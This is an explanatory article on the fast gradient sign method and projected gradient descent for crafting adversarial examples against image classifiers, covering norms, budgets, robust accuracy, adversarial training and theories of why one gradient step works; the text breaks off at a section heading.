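# The fast gradient sign method and its randomised variants

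## What is an adversarial example, and how is an attack measured?

An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In the usual demonstration, an image classifier labels a photograph correctly but mislabels an altered copy that looks the same to a person. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* as a way to make such inputs with little computation. FGSM computes a single gradient and moves every pixel value by the same small amount. The randomised variants first move to a random nearby point and compute the gradient there. Researchers use these attacks both to test networks and to train them.

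### Scores, loss and two kinds of gradient

A classifier takes an input $x$, such as the pixel values in an image, and returns one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of these powers. If the logits are 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "bird", the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability, in this case "cat".

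The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the scores fit the correct label $y$. Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, the numbers learned in training. Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct class. If the picture above shows a cat, the loss is $-\ln 0.67 \approx 0.41$. If it shows a bird, the loss is about 2.41.

The gradient of the loss with respect to a set of numbers lists how fast the loss changes as each number changes. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights, $\nabla_\theta L$, to adjust the weights so that the loss falls. An attack keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$, to change the image so that the loss rises. Each entry of the input gradient corresponds to one pixel value, and its sign shows whether a small increase or a small decrease in that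 value would raise the loss. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm that works backwards through a network's layers, can compute either gradient, so anyone who can train a network can also compute the gradient needed to attack it.

### Norms and the budget

"Slightly changed" needs a measure of distance. Write $\delta$ for the perturbation, the difference between the altered input and the original, and suppose that an input has three features which change by 3, −4 and 0. The three common norms give three sizes:

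$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| = 4, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{3^2 + 4^2 + 0^2} = 5, \qquad \|\delta\|_1 = 3 + 4 + 0 = 7.$$

The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single feature, the L2 norm is the straight-line distance, and the L1 norm is the total change. FGSM uses the L∞ norm, so an attacker may change every feature, but none by more than a budget $\varepsilon$. The inputs within this budget form the neighbourhood of $x$, a box centred on $x$ with sides of length $2\varepsilon$. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, caution that no distance metric perfectly measures what people see as similar.

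Image files usually store each colour value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255. Networks commonly receive these values rescaled to the range 0 to 1, so a change of 8 levels becomes 8/255, about 0.031, and 16 levels becomes 16/255, about 0.063. Papers differ in the scale they use for $\varepsilon$. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, always state it on the 0–255 scale, so their "$\varepsilon = 16$" is 16/255 on the 0–1 scale.

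Such changes are small at each pixel but add up across the image. An image in CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny colour pictures in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, or 3,072 features. Changing every feature by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 length of $\sqrt{3072} \times 8/255 \approx 1.74$. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, uses an L2 budget of only 0.5 for the same images, so results under the two norms are not interchangeable.

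The size of the budget is a convention. RobustBench uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, because the true label should survive any change that small. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objects that 8/255 is unrealistically strong, since even simple detectors spot the altered images almost perfectly. This objection matters more for defending a deployed system than for studying whether a network's labels are stable within the budget. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, researchers often allow 0.3, since the images are nearly pure black and white and people can still read them after the change. Budgets above 0.5 are too large to be meaningful, because an attacker could turn any picture flat grey. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov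 and colleagues, 2017) points to an earlier paper that claimed 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, which could only mean that its attack, FGSM alone, had failed to find adversarial examples that existed.

### The attacker's problem

With a budget fixed, the attacker looks for the perturbation that does the most damage:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y).$$

The attacker wants a wrong label, and the loss is an imperfect proxy for that goal. If the cross-entropy loss is below $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, the correct class has more than half the probability, so the predicted label must be right. If the loss is above $\ln k$ for $k$ classes (2.30 for ten), the correct class has probability below $1/k$, so some other class has a higher probability and the label is wrong. Between these values the label can be right or wrong, and an attack may raise the loss considerably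 without changing it.

This attack is untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts as a success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a class $t$ and minimises $L(\theta, x + \delta, t)$ instead. The distinction matters on ImageNet, where an untargeted attack may only change the label from one breed of sled dog to another. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) therefore targets the class the network rates least likely, which produces errors such as a dog labelled as an airplane.

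In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask researchers to state a threat model for every evaluation, meaning their assumptions about the adversary's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In a white-box attack, the adversary knows the network completely and can compute its gradients. In a transfer attack, the adversary computes the perturbation on a different network, then tries it on the target, hoping that the two share weaknesses.

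Nobody can solve the maximisation exactly for networks of practical size. Croce and colleagues note that finding the exact robust accuracy over a norm ball is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Every attack is therefore an approximation. A successful attack produces an adversarial example that anyone can check, but a failure doesn't rule out that a better attack would have succeeded.

### Projected gradient descent

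FGSM is usually compared with a stronger attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps instead of one. Mądry and colleagues use the following form of PGD.

1. Choose a random start by adding to each feature of $x$ a random number between $-\rho$ and $\rho$, with $\rho = \varepsilon$, and name the result $x^0$.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current point $x^t$ and keep only the sign of each entry.
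3. Move every feature by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction of its sign.
4. Project back into the neighbourhood: reset any feature that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value to the nearest permitted value, and keep all pixels in the valid range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

In one line, with $\Pi$ for the projection,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

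If a pixel's original value is 100 and the budget is 8 levels, the pixel may range from 92 to 108. With a step of 2, a random start at 105 and a gradient sign that stays positive, the pixel moves to 107 and then to 109, which the projection brings back to 108. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network with seven such steps and tested it with up to twenty. Because PGD recomputes the gradient as it moves, it can follow a curved loss surface, but it needs one backward pass per step. The basic iterative method of Kurakin and colleagues is the same loop without the random start.

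Since PGD starts from a random point, an attacker can run it several times from different points, called restarts, and keep the most damaging result. On an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attack, accuracy was 98.8% on clean digits and 95.6% under FGSM. A single run of 40-step PGD lowered it to 93.2%, twenty restarts to 90.4%, and twenty restarts of 100 steps to 89.3%. Testing with FGSM alone would have overestimated the network's accuracy under attack by more than six percentage points. Carlini and colleagues advise doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack still improves, and report that earlier work found at least ten random starting points effective.

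### Success rate and robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a network labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Because nobody can check every perturbation, researchers report accuracy under a specific attack and budget, which is an upper bound on robust accuracy. Certified methods give lower bounds, often very loose, by proving that no adversarial example exists around a given input.

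The success rate is the share of inputs that the attack causes the network to misclassify. Papers differ over inputs that the network gets wrong before any attack. Let $A$ be clean accuracy and $R$ robust accuracy, and suppose that inputs wrong beforehand stay wrong. Counting all inputs, or only those that were right beforehand, gives

$$S_{\text{all}} = 1 - R, \qquad S_{\text{correct}} = \frac{A - R}{A}.$$

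The choice of formula can greatly change the measured success rate, as the CIFAR-10 results of Mądry and colleagues show. They reported the accuracies for one adversarially trained network at a budget of 8/255, and the success rates are calculated from those accuracies using the two formulas.

| Attack | Network that supplied the gradients | Accuracy | Success rate, all images | Success rate, images right beforehand |
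|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% | 12.7% | 0% |
| FGSM | The target itself | 56.1% | 43.9% | 35.7% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The target itself | 50.0% | 50.0% | 42.7% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The target itself | 45.8% | 54.2% | 47.5% |
| FGSM | A separately trained copy | 67.0% | 33.0% | 23.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A separately trained copy | 64.2% | 35.8% | 26.5% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A copy trained on clean images only | 86.0% | 14.0% | 1.5% |

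In the last row, an attack that "succeeds" on 14% of all images has had almost no effect, because the network already misclassified nearly all of those images without it. The table also shows white-box attacks doing more damage than transferred ones, as expected. When the order reverses, something is usually wrong with the gradients. For example, *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) found that transferred one-step attacks caused a higher error rate than white-box ones on networks trained against one-step attacks.

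Several attacks together give a tighter bound on robust accuracy than any one of them, provided that an input counts as broken if any attack breaks it. AutoAttack, the standard test on RobustBench, runs four attacks in sequence and gives each one only the inputs that the earlier ones failed to break. Two of the four are versions of PGD with automatic step sizes, and one uses no gradients. Current evaluations still include FGSM alongside other measures. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports FGSM at 8/255 beside clean accuracy, PGD with 20 and 100 steps, and AutoAttack. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the defended CIFAR-10 models in *VanillaBench* (2026) have robust accuracies of 27% to 64%, against clean accuracies of 82% to 94%.

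Robust accuracy is hard to interpret without the perturbation budget. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that networks trained with PGD on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with a hundred classes, had a robust accuracy under AutoAttack of 23.78% at a budget of 8/255, 10.93% at 16/255 and 4.13% at 32/255.

### Training against attacks, and the need for a fast one

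Adversarial training puts the attacker's problem inside the training problem. Mądry and colleagues write it as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. The inner maximum is an attack on the current network; the outer minimum is ordinary training on whatever the attack returns. In practice each update perturbs a batch of images and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies this for smooth functions and exact inner maxima. Real networks offer neither, so the case for the procedure is empirical: the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily as training went on.

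Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images. The CIFAR-10 architecture in the table reaches 95.2% after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Adversarial training also takes more computation. Seven-step PGD needs seven backward passes to build each batch and an eighth to update the weights, while ordinary training needs only one. A one-step attack would reduce the total to two, but training on one-step attacks can make a model appear robust when it isn't.

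The pressure for speed is older than PGD. People had been evading machine-learning systems for years, and Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples*, trace the formal study of the problem back to spam filters. For deep networks the starting point is Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who coined the term "adversarial examples". They looked for the smallest perturbation that would produce a chosen wrong label $t$, by minimising

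$$c\,\|\delta\|_2 + L(\theta, x + \delta, t)$$

while keeping all pixels in the valid range. Their optimiser was L-BFGS, a general-purpose method that estimates the curvature of a function from a series of gradients. The constant $c$ sets the price of distance, and since the right value differs from image to image, they had to search over $c$ and solve the problem afresh for each value.

The attack worked on every network and every sample that Szegedy and colleagues tried. On MNIST, perturbations averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet 51% of them were still classified correctly. The direction of a perturbation evidently mattered far more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues also mixed adversarial examples into training and got a lower test error on a small network. But each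 example required a full optimisation, and new examples were needed whenever the weights changed, so Goodfellow and colleagues judged the approach impractical at the time. They wanted an attack fast enough to run inside the training loop, and accepted that its perturbations would not be the smallest possible, a limitation Carlini and Wagner later stressed.

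## How does one gradient produce an adversarial input?

Nobody can solve the attacker's problem exactly for a deep network, so Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the loss with a linear approximation around the original input and solved the simpler problem. The solution moves every feature by the full budget, up or down according to the sign of its entry in the gradient.

### Solving the linear problem

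Write $g = \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$ for the input gradient at the original input. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + g \cdot \delta, \qquad g \cdot \delta = \sum_i g_i \delta_i.$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $\delta$, so the attacker only has to maximise $g \cdot \delta$ while keeping every $|\delta_i|$ at or below $\varepsilon$. The L∞ budget makes this easy because it limits each feature separately. Moving one pixel uses up nothing that another pixel could have used, so the attacker can maximise each product $g_i \delta_i$ on its own. If $g_i$ is positive, the best choice is $\delta_i = +\varepsilon$; if it is negative, the best choice is $-\varepsilon$. Either way the product equals $\varepsilon |g_i|$, and therefore

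$$\delta = \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad g \cdot \delta = \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i| = \varepsilon \|g\|_1.$$

Suppose an input has three features with gradient entries 0.5, −2 and 0.1, and the budget lets each feature change by at most 0.1. FGSM changes the features by +0.1, −0.1 and +0.1, and the predicted rise in the loss is 0.05 + 0.2 + 0.01 = 0.26. The third feature has a twentieth of the second one's influence, but FGSM changes it by the same amount because changing one feature doesn't reduce how far the others can move.

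If a gradient entry is zero, every permitted change to that feature is equally good under the approximation, so *Norm-Constrained Flows and Sign-Based Optimization* (2025) allows any value between −1 and 1 in place of the sign. The usual convention is $\mathrm{sign}(0) = 0$, which leaves the feature unchanged.

The approximation ignores the curvature of the loss. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi, 2018) shows that the signed step is optimal up to an error of order $\varepsilon^2$. Halving a small budget therefore halves the increase in loss but cuts the error to about a quarter. This guarantees a good result for small enough budgets, but it doesn't establish whether 8/255 is small enough for a deep network.

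### Other budgets give other steps

The sign comes from the L∞ budget. Under an L2 budget, $\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon$, the features share one allowance, and a large change to one leaves less for the rest. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that $g \cdot \delta \le \|g\|_2 \|\delta\|_2$, with equality only if $\delta$ points in the same direction as $g$. The best perturbation is then the gradient itself, rescaled to length $\varepsilon$:

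$$\delta = \varepsilon\, \frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad g \cdot \delta = \varepsilon \|g\|_2.$$

Under an L1 budget, which limits the total change, the attacker should use the whole budget on the feature with the largest gradient entry. The solutions for the three-feature example are below.

| Norm of the budget (size 0.1) | Perturbation | Predicted rise in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | +0.1, −0.1, +0.1 | 0.26 |
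| L2 | +0.024, −0.097, +0.005 | 0.21 |
| L1 | 0, −0.1, 0 | 0.20 |

Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, derived all three from one formula. For a budget in the $L_p$ norm,

$$\delta_i = \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(g_i) \left( \frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_{p^*}} \right)^{1/(p-1)}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{p^*} = 1,$$

and the gain is $\varepsilon \|g\|_{p^*}$. As $p$ goes to infinity the exponent goes to zero and only the sign survives. At $p = 2$ the exponent is 1 and the formula returns the normalised gradient. The same algebra appears in the theory of training algorithms, with weights in place of pixels: *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (2024) derives sign descent, which updates each weight by the sign of its gradient, as steepest descent under the L∞ norm.

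The sign step and the L2 step each do worse under the other's size limit. If the gradient entries followed a normal distribution, the sign step would achieve about 80% of the gain of an L2 step of the same L2 length. An L2 step shrunk to fit inside the L∞ neighbourhood of a CIFAR-10 image would achieve only about a third of the sign step's gain, because its largest entry would reach the limit while most others were still far from it. Finlay and colleagues found the same pattern when they ran seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks. On every model and defence they studied, repeated sign steps did the most damage for a given L∞ size, and repeated L2 steps did the most for a given L2 size.

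The two versions sometimes share a symbol or a name. Kurakin and colleagues use $\varepsilon$ for the perturbation size in both, and Chan (2020) calls both FGSM in lecture slides, although the L2 version doesn't take the sign of the gradient.

### The algorithm

To attack one image, an attacker proceeds as follows.

1. Take the image $x$, its correct label $y$ and a budget $\varepsilon$ on the same scale as the pixel values.
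2. Run the network on $x$ and compute the loss.
3. Backpropagate from the loss to the pixels, with the weights fixed, to get $g$.
4. Replace each entry of $g$ with its sign.
5. Add $\varepsilon$ times the sign to each pixel value.
6. Clip the result: reset any value below the valid range to its minimum and any value above the range to its maximum.
7. Run the network on the new image and check whether the label has changed.

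For pixel values between 0 and 1, steps 2 to 6 amount to

$$x' = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(x + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))\big).$$

On the 0–255 scale with a budget of 8, a pixel value of 250 with a positive gradient would go to 258, and clipping brings it back to 255. The clipped image is still the best solution to the linear problem, because the valid range, like the budget, limits each feature separately. But clipping can considerably reduce the gain in loss. Most MNIST pixels are close to pure black or pure white, and a pure black pixel with a negative gradient cannot change because it is already as dark as possible.

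The original formula has no clipping step. Clipping is optional in CleverHans, a software library of standard attacks (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016, *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*). Two published results for "FGSM at 0.25" may therefore come from slightly different attacks.

Step 7 matters because the derivation doesn't guarantee a wrong label. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* calls every output an "adversarial image", whether or not the network misclassifies it. That usage is looser than the definition of an adversarial example used here.

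The attack requires only one backward pass. Multiplying the loss by a positive constant doesn't change the perturbation, because every gradient entry keeps its sign.

### Choosing the wrong label

For a targeted attack towards a class $t$, the derivation is the same except that $g$ is now the gradient of the loss for $t$ and the attacker minimises $g \cdot \delta$, so the sign in front of the step reverses:

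$$x' = x - \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, t)).$$

Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, describe the targeted attack as one step of gradient descent on the loss for the target class $t$. Clipping works as before. Kurakin and colleagues chose $t$ either at random or as the network's least likely class. The least-likely-class version does not need the correct label. A variant of ordinary FGSM also works without it, by raising the loss on whatever class the network currently predicts.

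The chain rule shows how the targeted and untargeted steps differ. Let $z_j$ be the logit of class $j$ and $p_j$ its probability. For the cross-entropy loss on the correct class $y$,

$$\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y) = \sum_{j \ne y} p_j \,\big(\nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_y\big).$$

The loss gradient is a sum over the wrong classes. Each contributes a direction that raises its own logit relative to the correct one, weighted by the probability the network already assigns to that class. If a network assigns a husky photograph 80% to "husky", 15% to "malamute" and the small remainder to all other classes, the malamute direction dominates. This is why untargeted attacks on ImageNet so often change the prediction from one dog breed to another. The least-likely-class attack instead raises the logit of a class that contributes almost nothing to this sum.

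Lyu and colleagues made the effect visible on MNIST by magnifying L2 perturbations tenfold. A 2 lost its bottom right corner and became a 7, and a 3 gained strokes that made it an 8. They attribute such cases to confusion between two classes, with the perturbation erasing one digit and drawing the other. Signed perturbations are usually harder to interpret. Goodfellow and colleagues plotted the optimal sign pattern for a model that separates 3s from 7s and found that a person would not readily recognize its connection to either digit. Taking the sign gives a pixel with almost no influence the same weight as one in the middle of a stroke.

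Pushing towards an implausible class doesn't weaken the attack if any error counts as success. Kurakin and colleagues ran the one-step least-likely-class attack on Inception v3, an undefended ImageNet classifier. Its accuracy fell from 78.4% to 30.8% at a budget of 2 levels and to 27.2% at 8 levels. These figures include all errors, whether or not the network chose the target class.

### A worked example with 100 weights

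Consider a linear model with two classes and 100 input features. It multiplies each feature $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds the products and a constant $b$, and returns the score $s = w \cdot x + b$. The logistic function $1/(1 + e^{-s})$ converts the score into the probability of the true class. Every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1. The input has a score of +1, so the model assigns the true class a probability of 73% and classifies the input correctly.

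The attacker has a budget of 0.2. To lower the score, the attacker subtracts 0.2 from each feature with a positive weight and adds 0.2 to each feature with a negative weight. Each change lowers the score by 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, and all 100 together lower it by 2:

$$s' = 1 - 100 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 = -1.$$

The true class now has a probability of 27%, and the predicted label is wrong. No feature contributed more than 1% of the change. A budget of just over 0.1 would have pushed the score below zero.

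Random changes of the same size would do almost nothing. If the attacker tossed a coin to move each feature by +0.2 or −0.2, most of the effects on the score would cancel. The score would typically move by about 0.2 in either direction, and fewer than one attempt in a million would lower it by 1 or more.

Taking the sign also makes the step much larger in this example. The gradient of the loss is $-(1 - 0.73)\,w$, so each entry has a size of only 0.027. Papernot and colleagues' report on CleverHans gives the FGSM formula without the sign, as $\varepsilon$ times the raw gradient. Following that formula literally would change each feature by about 0.005 and lower the score by about 0.05. The raw gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident, but the signed step keeps its full size as long as the entries aren't exactly zero.

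### Where one step is exact

The 100-weight model is a case of logistic regression, for which, as Goodfellow and colleagues note, FGSM is exact. Label the two classes +1 and −1, let $y$ be the correct one and let $w \cdot x + b$ be the score for class +1. The loss is

$$L = \ln\big(1 + e^{-y(w \cdot x + b)}\big).$$

This loss always rises when the margin $y(w \cdot x + b)$ falls, so the perturbation that lowers the margin most also raises the loss most. The margin is a linear function of the perturbation, and FGSM finds its minimum within the budget. The worst possible loss is therefore

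$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L = \ln\big(1 + e^{\,\varepsilon \|w\|_1 - y(w \cdot x + b)}\big),$$

however large the budget. The loss itself is curved, and the Taylor expansion does get its size wrong. In the worked example the expansion predicts a rise of 0.54, and the actual rise is 1.00, from 0.31 to 1.31. What is exact is the choice of perturbation, because curvature in the loss doesn't change which direction lowers the score.

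For logistic regression, FGSM finds the worst permitted perturbation, so a single gradient is enough to determine whether an adversarial example exists within the budget. FGSM fails only when the input's margin exceeds $\varepsilon \|w\|_1$, in which case no permitted perturbation can change the label.

This guarantee does not hold for linear models with three or more classes. Suppose a model has one feature $x$, and its logits are 1 for the true class, $x$ for class A and $-x$ for class B. At $x = 0$ the true class has the largest logit. Raising $x$ increases A's logit exactly as much as it decreases B's, so the gradient of the loss is zero and FGSM leaves the input unchanged, even though moving $x$ past 1 in either direction would change the label. A randomised attack would avoid this by first moving $x$ slightly to one side. For linear models, an attacker can also try each wrong class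 $j$ in turn, moving in the direction $\mathrm{sign}(w_j - w_y)$, and keep any attempt that succeeds. Goodfellow and colleagues observe that one perturbation cannot usually align with the weight vectors of all classes at once.

### Why more features help the attacker

If a linear model has $n$ weights with an average size of $m$, FGSM changes the score by $\varepsilon m n$. This change grows with $n$, even though no feature changes by more than $\varepsilon$. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this explains how changes near the limit of an image file's precision can add up to a large change in a model's output.

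How fast the effect grows depends on what happens to the weights. With weights fixed at 0.1, it grows in proportion to $n$. But scores on ordinary inputs would then grow too, and a fairer comparison shrinks the weights as features are added. If the weight vector keeps an L2 norm of 1 and its entries have equal size, each weight is $1/\sqrt{n}$ and the change in score is $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$. For a budget of 0.2 the two assumptions give:

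| Input | Number of features | Change in score, weights of 0.1 | Change in score, weight vector of length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| MNIST digit | 784 | 15.7 | 5.6 |
| CIFAR-10 image | 3,072 | 61.4 | 11.1 |
| Colour image, 224 × 224 pixels | 150,528 | 3,011 | 77.6 |

Under an L2 budget of 0.2, every entry in the last column would be 0.2. The entries grow only because of the shape of the L∞ neighbourhood. Its corners lie at a distance of $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$ from its centre, and FGSM moves the input to one of them in a single step.

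*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) notes that the link between input dimension and vulnerability is an old idea in the field. The paper separates the size of the image from the number of directions open to the attacker by confining perturbations to a smaller subspace of the input. The same distinction appears in the linear formula, where an attacker who may change only $k$ of the $n$ features gains $\varepsilon$ times the sum of $|g_i|$ over those $k$, however large the image is.

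### The first results

Goodfellow and colleagues illustrated the method with a photograph of a panda, which the ImageNet classifier GoogLeNet labelled as a gibbon after the attack. The budget was 0.007, which corresponds to one level of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion of the pixels to real numbers. (On a 0–1 scale one level would be about 0.004, so GoogLeNet's inputs evidently cover a wider range.)

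Error rates on whole test sets are stronger evidence than the famous picture, which is only one example. These rates count every misclassified input, including the few that the models got wrong before the perturbation.

| Model | Test data | Budget | Error under FGSM | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s only | 0.25 | 99% | – |
| Softmax classifier without hidden layers | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
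| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Twelve maxout networks, averaged | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% | – |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, preprocessed | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

A maxout network is a deep network in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. The logistic regression model had an error of 1.6% on unaltered digits. Because FGSM is exact for this model, its 99% error under attack is the true worst case within the perturbation budget, and the remaining 1% of digits have no adversarial example there. The errors for the deep networks are only lower bounds, since a better attack could raise them. Averaging twelve networks trained from different random seeds gave no real protection. Even an attack computed on one of the twelve gave the averaged model an error of 87.9%.

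The budgets in the table are large by later standards. The MNIST budget of 0.25 is about 64 of the 255 levels. The CIFAR-10 budget does not translate directly into colour levels, because preprocessing had left the image values with a standard deviation of about 0.5.

Kurakin and colleagues later tested FGSM on ImageNet with budgets from 2 to 32 levels, and the network misclassified between 63% and 69% of the images at every budget. On a linear two-class model, the same sixteenfold increase in the budget would have multiplied the change in score by sixteen.

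## Are networks linear enough to explain why one step works?

FGSM finds the worst-case perturbation exactly for logistic regression, but it also made deep networks misclassify most of their test images. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as evidence that deep networks behave almost linearly near ordinary inputs. Later proofs support their explanation for networks with random weights, but measurements on trained networks contradict its strongest form.

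### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that linearity is enough to explain adversarial examples, since small aligned changes to many inputs add up to a large change in the score. Earlier guesses had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Linearity also explains why attacks work on softmax regression, which has no hidden layers. To argue that deep networks are linear enough too, Goodfellow and colleagues pointed to how engineers build them. A ReLU unit returns its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise, so it is linear on each side of zero, which makes training easier. Sigmoid units flatten out for large inputs, so engineers tune them to stay mostly in their nearly linear middle range. On this view, the design choices that make networks easier to train also leave them vulnerable to attack.

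Under the linear explanation, a perturbation only needs a positive dot product with the gradient and a large enough budget, so adversarial examples should fill broad regions of the input space. Goodfellow and colleagues took one MNIST digit, a 4, and plotted the ten logits of a maxout network as $\varepsilon$ varied. The logits followed straight segments, and the network kept misclassifying the digit over a wide range of $\varepsilon$. This is modest evidence. It comes from one digit, and a maxout network is piecewise linear by construction, so the plot mainly shows that the network had few visible bends along that line.

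In "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", adversarial examples made for a deep maxout network often also fooled softmax regression, a linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The agreement was only 54.3% for a radial basis function (RBF) network, a strongly nonlinear model whose units respond only near a stored centre. The gap suggests that the maxout network had learned something close to a linear classifier. But even the RBF network's agreement is far above the 11% expected from guessing among nine wrong digits, so some of the agreement may come from the digits themselves, because almost any model would mistake a distorted 4 for a 9.

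The RBF network, which is less linear, still had an error of 55.4% under FGSM at a budget of 0.25, but its average confidence on those mistakes was only 1.2%, against 97.6% for the maxout network. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to build deep networks with the same property but couldn't train them well.

### Proofs for random networks

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) gave the explanation a mathematical form in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*. Their network has $d$ inputs, $k$ hidden units and one output:

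$$f(x) = \frac{a_1 \psi(w_1 \cdot x) + \cdots + a_k \psi(w_k \cdot x)}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

Here $\psi$ is the activation function, each $a_i$ is +1 or −1 at random, and the entries of each $w_i$ are independent normal variables with variance $1/d$. The sign of $f(x)$ is the predicted class. The input has length $\sqrt{d}$, so its features have a typical size of 1.

For smooth activations, with high probability, the output $f(x)$ is of order 1, the gradient has a length of order 1, and the curvature is at most of order $1/\sqrt{d}$, up to logarithmic factors. A step of length $s$ along the gradient therefore changes the output by about $s$, and curvature alters that change by at most about $s^2/(2\sqrt{d})$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, if $d = 3{,}072$ and the step has length 2, the linear change is 2 and the error is about 0.04. One step is enough to reverse the sign of the output, even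 though its length is less than 4% of the input's.

The theorem covers smooth activations when $k$ grows more slowly than exponentially in $d$. For ReLU it also requires somewhat more hidden units than inputs. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed the upper limit on width and extended the result to deeper fully connected networks. Its proof shows that the function is nearly linear along the gradient direction, which is the only direction the attack uses, rather than everywhere around the input.

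Image classifiers usually have convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. Daniely and Mehalel (2026) treat random networks of this kind in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, and show that one gradient step reverses the sign with probability at least 0.95. Suppose that the output is at most $a$ in size, that the gradient at the input has length at least $C$, and that the gradient changes by no more than $C/3$ within a distance of $2a/C$. The slope along the step then stays above $2C/3$, so a step of length $2a/C$ changes the output by at least

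$$\frac{2a}{C} \times \frac{2C}{3} = \frac{4a}{3} > a,$$

and the sign must change. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, widths that don't grow much from layer to layer, and a smooth activation, which excludes ReLU itself.

All three papers analyse a step along the gradient, the L2 version of the attack, whereas FGSM uses the gradient's signs. The difference matters little in the smooth two-layer case, because the function is nearly linear in every direction around the input and the gradient is spread evenly over the features. A sign step about 25% longer than the gradient step should therefore produce the same change. To match the step of length 2 in the example above, a sign step would move each feature by about 0.045. This argument doesn't extend to Montanari and Wu's theorem, which controls the function only along the gradient.

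A larger difference from the networks people use is that these networks have random weights, as a network does before training. Their output has no relation to any true label, so reversing its sign isn't a mistake in the usual sense. The proofs also rely on the weights being independent, but training makes them depend on the data and on one another.

Existing theorems about trained networks cover only narrow cases. Montanari and Wu cite a proof that trained two-layer ReLU networks are vulnerable if they classify their training set perfectly and the set contains at most about $\sqrt{d}$ examples, where $d$ is the input dimension. For inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images, that would be about 55 examples, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. *Feature Averaging* (2024) proves that gradient descent produces vulnerable networks on one family of data distributions, because the hidden units learn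 averages of several features instead of separating them. That mechanism depends on what the network learned, so it cannot explain why random networks are vulnerable.

### Counting the pieces along the line

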